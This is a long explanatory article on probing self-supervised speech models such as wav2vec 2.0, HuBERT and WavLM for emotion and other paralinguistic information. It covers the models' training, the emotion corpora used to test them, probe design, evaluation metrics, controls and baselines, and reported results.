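# Do self-supervised speech models encode emotion, stress and sarcasm, and how do probes tell delivery from words?

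## What is paralinguistic information, and what do self-supervised speech models learn from?

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from recordings of speech without transcripts or other labels, usually by predicting stretches of the signal hidden during training. Well-known examples are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which engineers use as the starting point for speech recognition, speaker identification and emotion recognition. For each short slice of audio, called a frame, the model computes vectors of numbers, called representations or features. To find out what these features contain besides the words, researchers hold the model's weights fixed and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the speech, such as the speaker's emotion, from the features alone. A high score doesn't prove that the model encodes emotion, because a probe can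 also score well by using something else that correlates with emotion in the data. Much of the work in this field consists of ruling that out.

### Words, delivery and speaker

A woman might say "That was great" sincerely after a concert, angrily to a colleague who has just deleted her file, or sarcastically after an hour of dull speeches. A transcript would show the same words each time. Those words, and the speech sounds that make them up, are the linguistic content. The pleasure, anger or mockery that her voice adds is paralinguistic information. A listener may also be able to tell that the speaker is probably a woman, or recognize her as someone they know. These speaker traits stay much the same whatever she says and however she feels. In *Towards Paralinguistic-Only Speech Representations for End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ioannides, Owen and colleagues (2023) describe linguistic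 content as "What was said?" and paralinguistic information as "How was it said?", and put speaker identity, along with a person's habitual pitch range and loudness, in a separate category.

The three kinds of information are hard to separate in the speech signal because they all affect prosody, which is the combination of pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm. In Mandarin, the pitch contour of a syllable determines which word it is, so pitch is part of the linguistic content. In English, a raised pitch may indicate fear, surprise, a question or a speaker with a high voice. *On the Utility of Self-Supervised Models for Prosody-Related Tasks* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates these functions partly by time scale. Cues to emotion and identity tend to hold steady over many utterances, while tones and stress patterns are tied tightly to particular syllables. Between these, speakers convey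 attitude, intent and turn-taking through patterns that last from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds and line up only loosely with the words.

Research groups also define paralinguistic information differently. Lin and colleagues count marking speaker identity as a paralinguistic function, but Ioannides and colleagues do not. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) treats emotion as a speaker attribute, along with gender, pitch, tempo and energy. So a claim that a model "captures paralinguistic information" may be about emotion in one paper and about recognising voices in another.

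Emotion, speaker and wording can all affect the same acoustic features of speech. In *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, Major and Chatterjee (2026) analysed 1,440 clips in which 24 actors speak the same two sentences in different emotions, and expressed pitch, loudness and duration relative to each actor's own neutral delivery. At normal intensity, surprised sentences had the most variable pitch, and angry, disgusted and happy ones varied more than calm, sad or fearful ones. The women raised their average pitch further above neutral than the men did, and pitch also differed measurably between the two sentences. Loudness depended heavily on the individual actor. At normal intensity, the factors common to all actors explained 51 percent of the variance in average loudness, and a model that also gave each actor a personal pattern across the emotions explained 85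 percent.

The word "stress" has three meanings in this literature. Lexical stress is the syllable that a word's standard pronunciation makes prominent. For example, English speakers stress the start of "record" when it is a noun and the end when it is a verb. Lexical stress is part of the linguistic content. Emphasis, or sentence stress, is a speaker's choice to make one word stand out, as in "I said *Tuesday*", usually to highlight or contrast something. An ordinary transcript omits emphasis, although it changes what a listener takes the sentence to imply. Psychological stress is strain in the speaker, which may or may not be audible. Researchers study it by recording people under pressure. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes a typical example, the MuSE dataset, for which 28 University of Michigan students each came in once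 during final exams and once afterward.

### How the models work

The three models have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their training task. The input is the raw waveform, 16,000 numbers per second. A convolutional encoder, made of seven blocks of small filters that slide along the waveform, turns it into a sequence of vectors. Each vector summarises 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new one starts every 20 milliseconds, so there are about 50 per second. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, each of which updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others in the recording, so that it also reflects the surrounding sound.

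The base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM each have 12 transformer layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 95 million weights. The large versions each have 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and about 317 million weights. HuBERT also has an extra-large version with 48 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. A three-second clip yields roughly 150 vectors at every layer, and a probe can use any of those layers.

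What the weights end up computing depends on the training exercise. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues hid about 49 percent of the encoder's output frames, in spans that averaged 299 milliseconds, longer than a typical single speech sound. One fixed, learned vector stood in for every hidden frame. Meanwhile a separate component, the quantiser, converted each original frame into an entry from a finite inventory, built from two codebooks of 320 entries each. For every hidden frame, the transformer has to produce an output vector *c* that lies closer to the true entry *q* than to 100 wrong ones, called distractors. The loss for one frame is

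$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c, q)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over the true entry and the 100 distractors, and κ is a constant, 0.1, that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. A further term encourages the model to use all the codebook entries.

The distractors come from other hidden frames of the same utterance, so they share its speaker, microphone and, mostly, mood. The model therefore cannot pick out the right entry using only a property that stays constant throughout the utterance. Such a property may still help indirectly, because how a voice sounds in one vowel is a good guide to how it will sound in the next.

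*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) trains without distractors. It labels every frame of the training audio automatically by clustering, then trains a network to predict the labels of hidden frames from the audio around them. In the first round, Hsu and colleagues sorted the frames into 100 clusters using MFCCs, a compact description of the shape of the sound spectrum, long used in speech recognition, that keeps little of the speaker's pitch. In the second round, they clustered features from the sixth transformer layer of the network they had just trained, this time into 500 groups, and trained again on these better labels. The large model learned from a further set of labels, derived from the ninth layer of the second-round base model.

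WavLM predicts the same labels as HuBERT, but from harder input. For 20 percent of utterances, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, mixed a second sound into less than half of the recording, while the labels still came from the clean original. The added sound was always another person talking for the base model, but it was background noise one time in ten for the large model and a variant called Base+. When two voices overlap, the network can predict the right labels only by following the main speaker and ignoring the other. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes it represent speaker identity without speaker labels.

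### What one might expect the features to contain

There are good reasons to expect such training to preserve far more than the words. A hidden stretch of speech has a pitch, a loudness and a voice as well as phonemes, and all of these leave traces in the audio on either side. Hsu and colleagues begin *HuBERT* with this aim, writing that a faithful representation of speech includes non-lexical information about its delivery, such as speaker identity, emotion and hesitation. They also argue that a self-supervised task forces a model to represent the entire input signal, while a model trained to imitate transcripts needs only the information required to produce them.

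That last claim seems too strong for HuBERT's training task. The network receives the whole signal but has to predict one of 500 labels for each frame. Its features will encode pitch or vocal strain to the extent that these cues help predict the labels, and they may not help much.

One reason to doubt that self-supervised speech models encode paralinguistic information is the purpose they were built for. Li, Mohamied and colleagues (2022) observe in *Exploration of a Self-Supervised Speech Model* that the aim of better automatic transcription has driven most of the design of popular models. Baevski and colleagues, for example, judged wav2vec 2.0 by its word error rate and by phoneme recognition, and Hsu and colleagues tuned HuBERT for transcription too. Chen and colleagues say that speech recognition requires a network to discard speaker characteristics.

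These models also trained mostly on read speech. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned from LibriVox, a collection of copyright-free books read aloud by volunteers. The base models used 960 hours of it and the large ones up to 60,000. A volunteer may act out a quarrel between two characters, but isn't talking with anyone, so the recordings lack interruptions and sarcasm aimed at a listener. Chen and colleagues considered this a weakness and gathered 94,000 hours for WavLM, adding European Parliament speeches and a collection that includes podcasts and YouTube videos. Even so, 60,000 of those hours, about 64 percent, are the same audiobooks. Only WavLM Large and Base+ trained on the broader mix, while WavLM Base used just the 960 hours of audiobooks, so a result for "WavLM" is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

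The pessimistic argument is weaker than it seems, though. The developers cared about transcripts, but pretraining never uses them. None of the losses above penalises vectors for carrying information about the speaker's mood, but they may not reward it either. Fine-tuning for speech recognition is different because engineers continue the training with transcripts, which changes the weights to suit them. The pretrained models presumably retain some information about delivery, but only measurement can show how much, and at which layers.

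### The recordings that researchers test on

Measurement needs speech with emotion labels, and four English corpora come up again and again.

| Corpus | Speakers | Size | What they say | Emotion labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 professional actors | 1,440 speech clips | Two fixed sentences | Neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprise, disgust |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors in five pairs | 10,039 utterances, about 12 hours | Scripted plays and improvised scenes | Nine categories, including "other"; ratings of valence, arousal and dominance |
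| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | Over 3,600 podcast speakers | 267,905 turns, 409 hours | Unscripted talk | Eight categories plus "other"; ratings of valence, arousal and dominance |
| MELD | Cast of the TV series *Friends* | About 13,000 utterances in 1,433 dialogues | Scripted television dialogue | Anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness, surprise |

Only RAVDESS has fixed sentences. In *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) had every actor say "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", twice in each emotion and at two levels of intensity (neutral has only one). That gives 60 speech clips per actor. The full database has 7,356 files because it also contains singing and video. Since every emotion comes with the same words, a classifier that knew only the transcript could do no better than chance, which is why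 Li and colleagues chose RAVDESS. The actors' voices still differ, so researchers have to keep the test speakers out of the training data.

This control makes the speech less natural. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, object that actors who deliver set sentences often produce exaggerated or stereotypical emotion. Livingstone and Russo did ask their actors to feel the emotion before speaking and gave them as long as they needed. They had also auditioned 58 people and kept the 24 whose expressions rated best for accuracy, intensity and genuineness. RAVDESS therefore tests whether features carry delivery when the delivery is unusually clear. A model could do well on it and still miss mild irritation in an ordinary conversation.

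In the other three corpora the words vary freely and often match the emotion. IEMOCAP is the standard benchmark. A little over half of it consists of plays chosen for their emotional content, and the actors improvised the rest around situations designed to bring out particular feelings. People acting out a loss will tend to use words about loss. The University of Southern California, which distributes the corpus, says that at least three annotators judged each utterance. They chose a category and also rated valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (weak to strong). Few studies use all the categories. Li and colleagues followed common practice by merging "happy" with "excited" and keeping four classes, which left 5,500 utterances.

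MSP-Podcast is the most natural of the four and by far the largest. Busso and colleagues cut 6,007 podcasts into turns of roughly 3 to 11 seconds, used emotion-recognition models to pick out turns that seemed likely to be emotional, and had at least five people label each one. The labels include the same three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7 (*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, 2026). Because models made the first selection, the corpus may contain more emotion that earlier models could already detect and less subtle emotion. The corpus grew for years before its final release. Version 1.6, which *Representation learning through cross-modal conditional teacher-student training for speech emotion recognition* (2021) used, had 84 hours, about a fifth of the present total, so scores on "MSP-Podcast" from different years may come from different data.

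The labels also record different things. RAVDESS labels give the emotion the actor was asked to express, while labels in IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and MELD give the emotion perceived by other people, who could hear the words. If a podcaster describes a funeral in a level voice and the raters choose "sadness", the label is reasonable but has little to do with the voice.

MELD also shows the reverse case. Its dialogues first appeared in EmotionLines, a text dataset that crowd workers labeled from transcripts. For *MELD* (2018), Poria, Hazarika and colleagues had three graduate students label the utterances again while watching the video. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.34 to 0.43. Some of that may be due to the change of annotators, but some of the new labels suggest that the video mattered too. "This guy fell asleep!" went from an unspecified emotion to anger.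 In another scene, a character says "Great, now he is waving back" in a flat tone, and the label is disgust despite the cheerful words. The annotators could also see the character frown, a cue that no speech model receives.

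## How does a probe test what a speech representation contains?

To test whether HuBERT Base encodes emotion, a researcher might pass each acted clip in RAVDESS through the network once and save the output vectors of the convolutional encoder, usually numbered layer 0, and of each of the 12 transformer layers. A three-second clip gives 13 tables, each with about 150 rows (one per frame) and 768 columns. The researcher then trains a probe on these tables, leaving HuBERT's weights unchanged.

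A RAVDESS label describes a whole clip, so she averages the 150 rows into a single vector of 768 numbers. Phonemes and pitch values belong to single moments, so probes for these take one frame at a time. Averaging discards the order of the frames, so a quantity that rises through the clip has the same mean as one that falls through the same values. This may lose less information than it seems to, because a single transformer vector can already carry some trace of the pitch movement around it. Still, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, note that a probe on averaged vectors can't learn to use local or time-ordered cues.

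There are two common ways to deal with the layers. One is to train a separate probe on each layer and plot the scores as a curve. Chiu and colleagues did this for 11 models, picked the layer with the best score on a validation set, and reported that layer's score on a separate test set. In *InsideSSL* (2026), probes of this kind for phonemes, pitch and speaker identity each did best at particular depths. The other way is to let the training choose a mixture,

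$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where *x*ᵢ is the table of vectors from layer *i* and *w*ᵢ is a single number that the training adjusts along with the probe. Zaiem and colleagues force these weights to be positive and to sum to one. It is tempting to read them as a map of where the information sits, but a layer whose vectors contain large numbers can dominate the sum with a small weight. Lin and colleagues therefore also took the typical size of each layer's vectors into account when they estimated its contribution.

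The simplest probe is logistic regression, also called a linear probe. For each emotion, it multiplies the clip's vector by 768 weights and adds a constant, then converts the eight totals into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigned to the correct emotion. A probe with a hidden layer first turns the 768 numbers into, say, 500 new ones, sets the negative ones to zero, and does the same calculation on the result. This lets it pick up combinations that a linear probe can't express, such as a high value in one position that counts only if the value in another is low.

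Finally, she scores the probe on clips she didn't use to train it or to choose the layer. If she picked the best of 13 layers by their scores on the test clips, luck would inflate the winning score. The test speakers should also not appear in the training clips, for reasons a later section explains.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of test clips that the probe labels correctly, and it can mislead when one label is common. Chiu and colleagues trained and tested on a corpus in which 16 percent of recordings are emotional and the rest are labeled "neutral". A classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right about 84 percent of the time, if the test set has the same mix. Their probes scored between 88.5 and 94.0 percent on emotion, a much smaller gain over 84 percent than over the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing among eight emotions. The test set also had only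 200 utterances. The six smaller models scored between 88.5 and 91.0 percent, a difference of five utterances, which is too small to show which of the six is best.

Unweighted accuracy, also called balanced accuracy or unweighted average recall, keeps common labels from inflating the score by counting every emotion equally. The researcher calculates the share of correct answers for each of the eight emotions, then averages the shares. The classifier that always answers "neutral" gets 100 percent on one emotion and zero on the other seven, which averages to 12.5 percent. Emotion researchers often call ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy" because common classes weigh more in it.

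The F1 score suits tasks with one class of interest, such as detecting sarcasm. Precision is the share of clips the probe labeled sarcastic that are sarcastic, and recall is the share of sarcastic clips it identified. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. On a test set that is half sarcastic, a classifier that labels every clip sarcastic has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it can't tell the two classes apart. If the researcher instead computes F1 for both classes and averages them, the same classifier gets 0.33, so readers need to know which version a paper used.

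For ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, which are numbers on a scale, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here *x* stands for the predictions, *y* for the human ratings, μ for a mean and σ² for a variance. A perfect match gives 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC drops when the predictions are on the wrong scale. If raters give three clips arousal scores of 2, 4 and 6 and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.8 because the predictions span too narrow a range. Predictions of 4, 5 and 6, which are also too high on average, lower the CCC to about 0.62.

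None of these measures allows a comparison between different properties. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single frames from the base version of wav2vec 2.0 and got a balanced accuracy of 94.5 percent for the speaker's identity and 70.3 percent for the phoneme, each at its best layer. The higher speaker score doesn't mean that the model mostly encodes voices, because the tasks differ in the number of classes and in how finely the classes divide up the sound, and a property can be easy to decode while accounting for little of what the vectors contain. Shen and colleagues suggest reversing the regression. Their "encoding probe" predicts the model's vectors from a list of known properties (acoustics, phonemes, speaker, syntax, words). They then drop one group of properties at a time and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

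### Present or accessible?

It is natural to say that a successful probe shows that emotion is "in" the representation. In one sense this is trivial. The model computes its vectors from the waveform and from nothing else, and by a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else:

$$I(Y; f(X)) \leq I(Y; X)$$

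where *X* is the waveform, *f* is the network up to some layer, *Y* is the emotion label and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. So no layer of any speech model holds more about the speaker's emotion than the raw recording does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this one step further for BERT, a model of written text. Two different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from the vectors, and the vectors then hold exactly as much information as the sentence. If the same is true of a speech model, the answer to "does it contain emotion?" is yes whenever the audio does, even for a network with random weights.

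A linear classifier would do very poorly on the 48,000 raw numbers of a three-second recording and much better on HuBERT's vectors, because the vectors leave it less work to do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message holds the same information as the plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it, but it is useless to a reader who can't. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the information usable.

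They turn this into a definition by first fixing a family of predictors, written 𝒱, for example all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about *Y* after seeing *X* is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information is the fall in cross-entropy that comes from having *X* at all:

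$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If eight emotions are equally common, a predictor without the recording does best by assigning each a probability of one eighth, which gives an average loss of 3 bits per clip. If the best linear classifier on some layer reduces the loss to 1.2 bits, that layer has 1.8 bits of linearly usable information about emotion. If 𝒱, the family of allowed predictors, includes every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With any smaller family, a layer can have more usable information than the waveform, which is roughly what pretraining is meant to achieve.

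The result of a probing experiment depends on both the representation and the family of probes used. A trained probe never quite matches the best probe in its family, so its score is a lower bound on the information that family could extract. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (2024), a study of HuBERT, accordingly aims to find "at least how much information is present in the representations". A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that the probe can't read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second case, in which a strongly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

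A property can also be easy to decode but have no effect on what the model does. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and that the probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the property for its own predictions. He describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained text models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's vectors. Similarly, HuBERT might carry a trace of irritation in every frame without it ever affecting which cluster the model predicts. Showing that a model uses a property requires changing that property inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

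Moon and Brenner (2026), in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*, added a separate stream of pitch and loudness features to a speech recogniser built on frozen HuBERT. The stream needs extra trainable modules, so they also trained a version with the same modules and a stream of zeros. Across three corpora of spontaneous speech, the version with zeros had a word error rate 0.71 to 1.45 percentage points lower than the plain recogniser. Replacing the zeros with the real features changed the error rate by less than 0.1 point in either direction. Without the version fed zeros, the improvement from the extra modules would have looked like a benefit of prosody.

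### How large should the probe be?

Moon and Brenner's problem also arises inside the probe, because the probe is trained too. A linear probe with 768 inputs and eight emotions has 6,152 parameters. A probe with one hidden layer of 500 units, the design Chiu and colleagues used, has 388,508. RAVDESS has 1,440 clips, so the linear probe has about four parameters per clip and the larger one about 270. Chiu and colleagues reduced the problem by training on 212,400 utterances, but many emotion corpora are closer in size to RAVDESS.

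Even a linear probe can memorise its training data. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any set of 769 points into any two groups, so a linear probe trained on several hundred clips could fit completely random labels. Memorising raises the score on test clips only if they share something with the training clips that goes along with the label, such as the speaker, the sentence or the microphone.

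In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a text model. Because English words recur constantly, such a probe could succeed by recognising a word and recalling its usual tag. To test this, they built a control task that uses the same 45 labels but assigns one at random to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might always be tag 17. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

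| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on random labels. The probe's 97.3 percent on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by grammar, since the same probe does almost as well on random labels. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables inputs during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

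Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Plots of emotion accuracy against depth in a speech model could have a similar problem, because the lower layers may do better only by making the voice or the recording conditions easier to recognise.

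Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for weak probes. If the aim is to estimate how much information a representation holds, they argue, the probe with the best score gives the tightest estimate, however complex, and there is no real difference between a probe that "learned the task" and a representation that encodes it. They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, when speakers memorise much of their own language. Given that aim, they are right, but they accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the particular model. Their own probes were far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, as sources for predicting part of speech in 11 languages. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they can't hold less information than fastText's. Yet with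 strong probes, each the best of 50 trained models, BERT was ahead in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. The probes were measuring how easily the information could be extracted with a limited training set, and the paper ends by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction directly.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. It replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The count includes the probe's complexity as well as its mistakes, so memorising the labels adds to it.

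For speech, it seems best to report both linear and larger probes, since they support different claims. If a linear probe does well on emotion and poorly on a suitable control, the model's representation already separates the clips by something close to emotion. A larger probe is the better choice before claiming that emotion is absent, because a simple probe can miss some structure. Hewitt and Liang found that hidden layers helped on the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on, with 92.3 percent against 89.0 for the simplest probe.

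Choosing a control is harder in speech than in text. Belinkov notes that giving each word a random label suits properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend this to properties of whole sentences, which is what emotion usually is. A control can instead tie the random labels to another variable that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a language model's internal state from one run to another will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper uses two controls for this. One gives every state at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the true labels among the states at that position. A researcher could do the same with speakers in an emotion corpus. Shuffling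 the labels among one speaker's clips preserves how often that person sounds angry but removes every other link between sound and label. If the probe still scores above what class frequencies alone would give, it does so by recognising speakers and the emotions they usually express.

### When the probe changes the ranking

Many papers use probes to compare models, but when the task is recognizing emotion in speech, the ranking of the models can depend on the choice of probe. Belinkov mentions a few text studies in which the ranking stayed the same across probes, but calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal.

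Zaiem and colleagues tested nine frozen speech models on several tasks, using two probes for each task. For emotion they used the four-class version of IEMOCAP and held out one of its ten speakers at a time. The smaller probe averages the frames and applies one linear layer, as in SUPERB, the standard benchmark for speech models. The larger is ECAPA-TDNN, a network from speaker verification that uses patterns over time and has over seven million parameters. The models include data2vec, which learns to predict its own internal vectors for hidden stretches of audio, and DistilHuBERT, a compressed HuBERT.

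| Model | Accuracy with linear probe (rank) | Accuracy with ECAPA-TDNN (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 (1) | 77.4 (2) |
| HuBERT Large | 71.3 (2) | 71.5 (7) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 69.3 (3) | 68.4 (9) |
| HuBERT Base | 67.5 (4) | 78.2 (1) |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.1 (5) | 72.6 (4) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.4 (6) | 73.2 (3) |
| DistilHuBERT | 65.0 (7) | 72.4 (5) |
| data2vec Large | 64.1 (8) | 71.3 (8) |
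| data2vec Base | 63.0 (9) | 72.0 (6) |

wav2vec 2.0 Large falls from third place to last, and HuBERT Base rises from fourth to first. With the linear probe every large model beats its smaller sibling, but with the larger probe only WavLM Large does. Zaiem and colleagues give the rank correlation between the two columns as 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order, and the accuracies above work out to 0.22. For speech recognition on LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus on which most of these models trained, it was 0.97.

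Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Six of the nine models are within two points of each other in the right-hand column, and a corpus with ten speakers can't reliably separate them. By contrast, the error rates of the best and worst models on LibriSpeech differ by a factor of more than four. But HuBERT Base gains almost eleven points while wav2vec 2.0 Large loses one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

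The two probes also used different layers. The linear probe put nearly all its weight on a single high layer (the last one for HuBERT and WavLM), while the larger probe, ECAPA-TDNN, spread its weight across layers, including low ones. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear probe may be using the words and the larger one mainly the sound. To test this, they fixed the mixture of layers in advance. ECAPA-TDNN averaged 73.3 percent over four models with its own mixture and 68.6 percent with the linear probe's, while the linear probe did about equally well with either. So part of the larger probe's advantage comes from using layers whose emotional cues a linear classifier on averaged frames can't pick up.

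They conclude that benchmarks should use larger probes. This is good advice for an engineer choosing a model, since the finished system will have a capable classifier anyway. It is worse advice for measuring what pretraining has made accessible, because a probe with seven million parameters can learn a lot by itself. ECAPA-TDNN reached 65.7 percent when they gave it plain spectrograms and averaged 73.0 percent with features from the nine models, so pretraining added about 7 points. With the linear probe, spectrograms gave 48.5 percent and the models averaged 67.7, so pretraining added about 19 points.

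A phoneme experiment shows a similar reversal at a much smaller scale. Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026), in *S-JEPA*, introduced a speech model with six transformer layers. For each hidden frame, it predicts a set of probabilities over clusters, where HuBERT would predict a single cluster. They probed the last layers of S-JEPA, WavLM Base and HuBERT Base for the phoneme in each frame. WavLM scored higher than S-JEPA with a linear probe, 86.1 percent to 82.8, but S-JEPA scored higher with a probe that had two hidden layers of 256 units, 88.0 to 87.5. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the probe. The added layers raised S-JEPA's score by 5.2 points and WavLM's by only 1.4. Ioannides and colleagues infer that S-JEPA encodes phonemes in a less linear form, which is consistent with these results. However, the test covers only each model's final layer, which in a 12-layer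 network may not be the best one for phonemes.

### What to compare a score with

A probe's 70 percent accuracy on four emotions means little without the scores of simpler methods on the same clips. The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label. A probe that does not beat this baseline gives no evidence that the representation encodes emotion. The baseline is only 13.3 percent on RAVDESS, where seven of the emotions have 192 clips each and neutral has 96, so nearly any success there is informative. It is around 84 percent on the corpus that Chiu and colleagues used.

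Filterbank features show whether pretraining was needed. They are the energies in typically 80 frequency bands for each short frame of sound, computed without a learned model. Lin and colleagues add the rate at which each band changes, for 240 numbers per frame. Anger is often loud, and loudness is easy to detect from these energies, which is how a linear probe gets 48.5 percent on IEMOCAP without a speech model. A speech model that does no better than filterbanks has not made the property more accessible. For example, Zaiem and colleagues found that two of the nine models did worse than spectrograms on speaker verification with the larger probe. The comparison is fair only if both use the same probe.

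An untrained network has the same architecture as the model under test but random weights. Comparing the two helps isolate what training contributed, because a random network still passes on much of its input in a form a probe can use. Hewitt and Liang trained a hidden-layer probe to predict part of speech from an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers. It reached 97.1 percent accuracy, against 97.3 and 97.0 for the two trained layers, so on accuracy alone training appeared to add nothing. But selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second trained layer, which indicates that the probe on the untrained network was mostly recognising words. A random speech network would presumably pass on loudness and timing in the same way.

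It also helps to compare a probe's score with an upper reference. Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, and a network trained end to end to predict the property. When annotators often disagree on the emotion labels, no probe should be expected to come near 100 percent accuracy.

None of these comparisons shows whether the score came from the delivery or the words. A text-only baseline, in which a language model is given only the transcript, helps separate the two. Lin and colleagues ran one on sentiment, using recordings with human ratings from very negative to very positive. All 15 of their speech models beat filterbanks, but only about a third beat the text-only baseline. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, since they adjusted all the weights of the language model and kept the speech models frozen. Even so, a frozen speech model that scores below the baseline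 gives no evidence that it encodes anything beyond the words. Beating the baseline is better evidence, but still incomplete, because a recording also contains information about who is speaking, which a transcript mostly lacks.

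## Can emotion be read from frozen speech representations?

Emotion can be read from frozen speech representations without much difficulty. On acted recordings with seven or eight emotions, small probes on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM features are right five or six times as often as chance, even for speakers not in the training data. Accuracy depends heavily on the layer, and the best layer is usually near the middle of the network.

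### An early experiment on wav2vec 2.0

In 2022, Li and colleagues froze three versions of the wav2vec 2.0 base model: the pretrained model and two copies trained further on transcribed audiobooks for automatic speech recognition (ASR fine-tuning), one on 100 hours and one on 960. They trained a separate probe on each layer of each model, with two hidden layers of 128 and 16 units. For RAVDESS, they divided the 24 actors into four groups and tested on each group after training on the other three, so no test speaker appeared in training. For IEMOCAP, they followed earlier work and used five folds.

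| Features from wav2vec 2.0 Base | IEMOCAP, 4 emotions (%) | RAVDESS, 8 emotions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Pretrained, best layer | 65.2 (layer 6) | 70.6 (layer 5) |
| Pretrained, last layer | 59.4 | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 100 hours, last layer | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuned on 960 hours, best layer | 65.6 | 70.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 960 hours, last layer | 51.6 | 46.6 |

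Li and colleagues call their measure unweighted accuracy. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a thesis that presents the same experiments, uses that term for ordinary accuracy, which is usually called weighted accuracy. By that definition, always answering with the most common emotion would score above 25 percent on IEMOCAP, where the four classes differ in size. The definition hardly matters on RAVDESS, where the classes are nearly equal in size.

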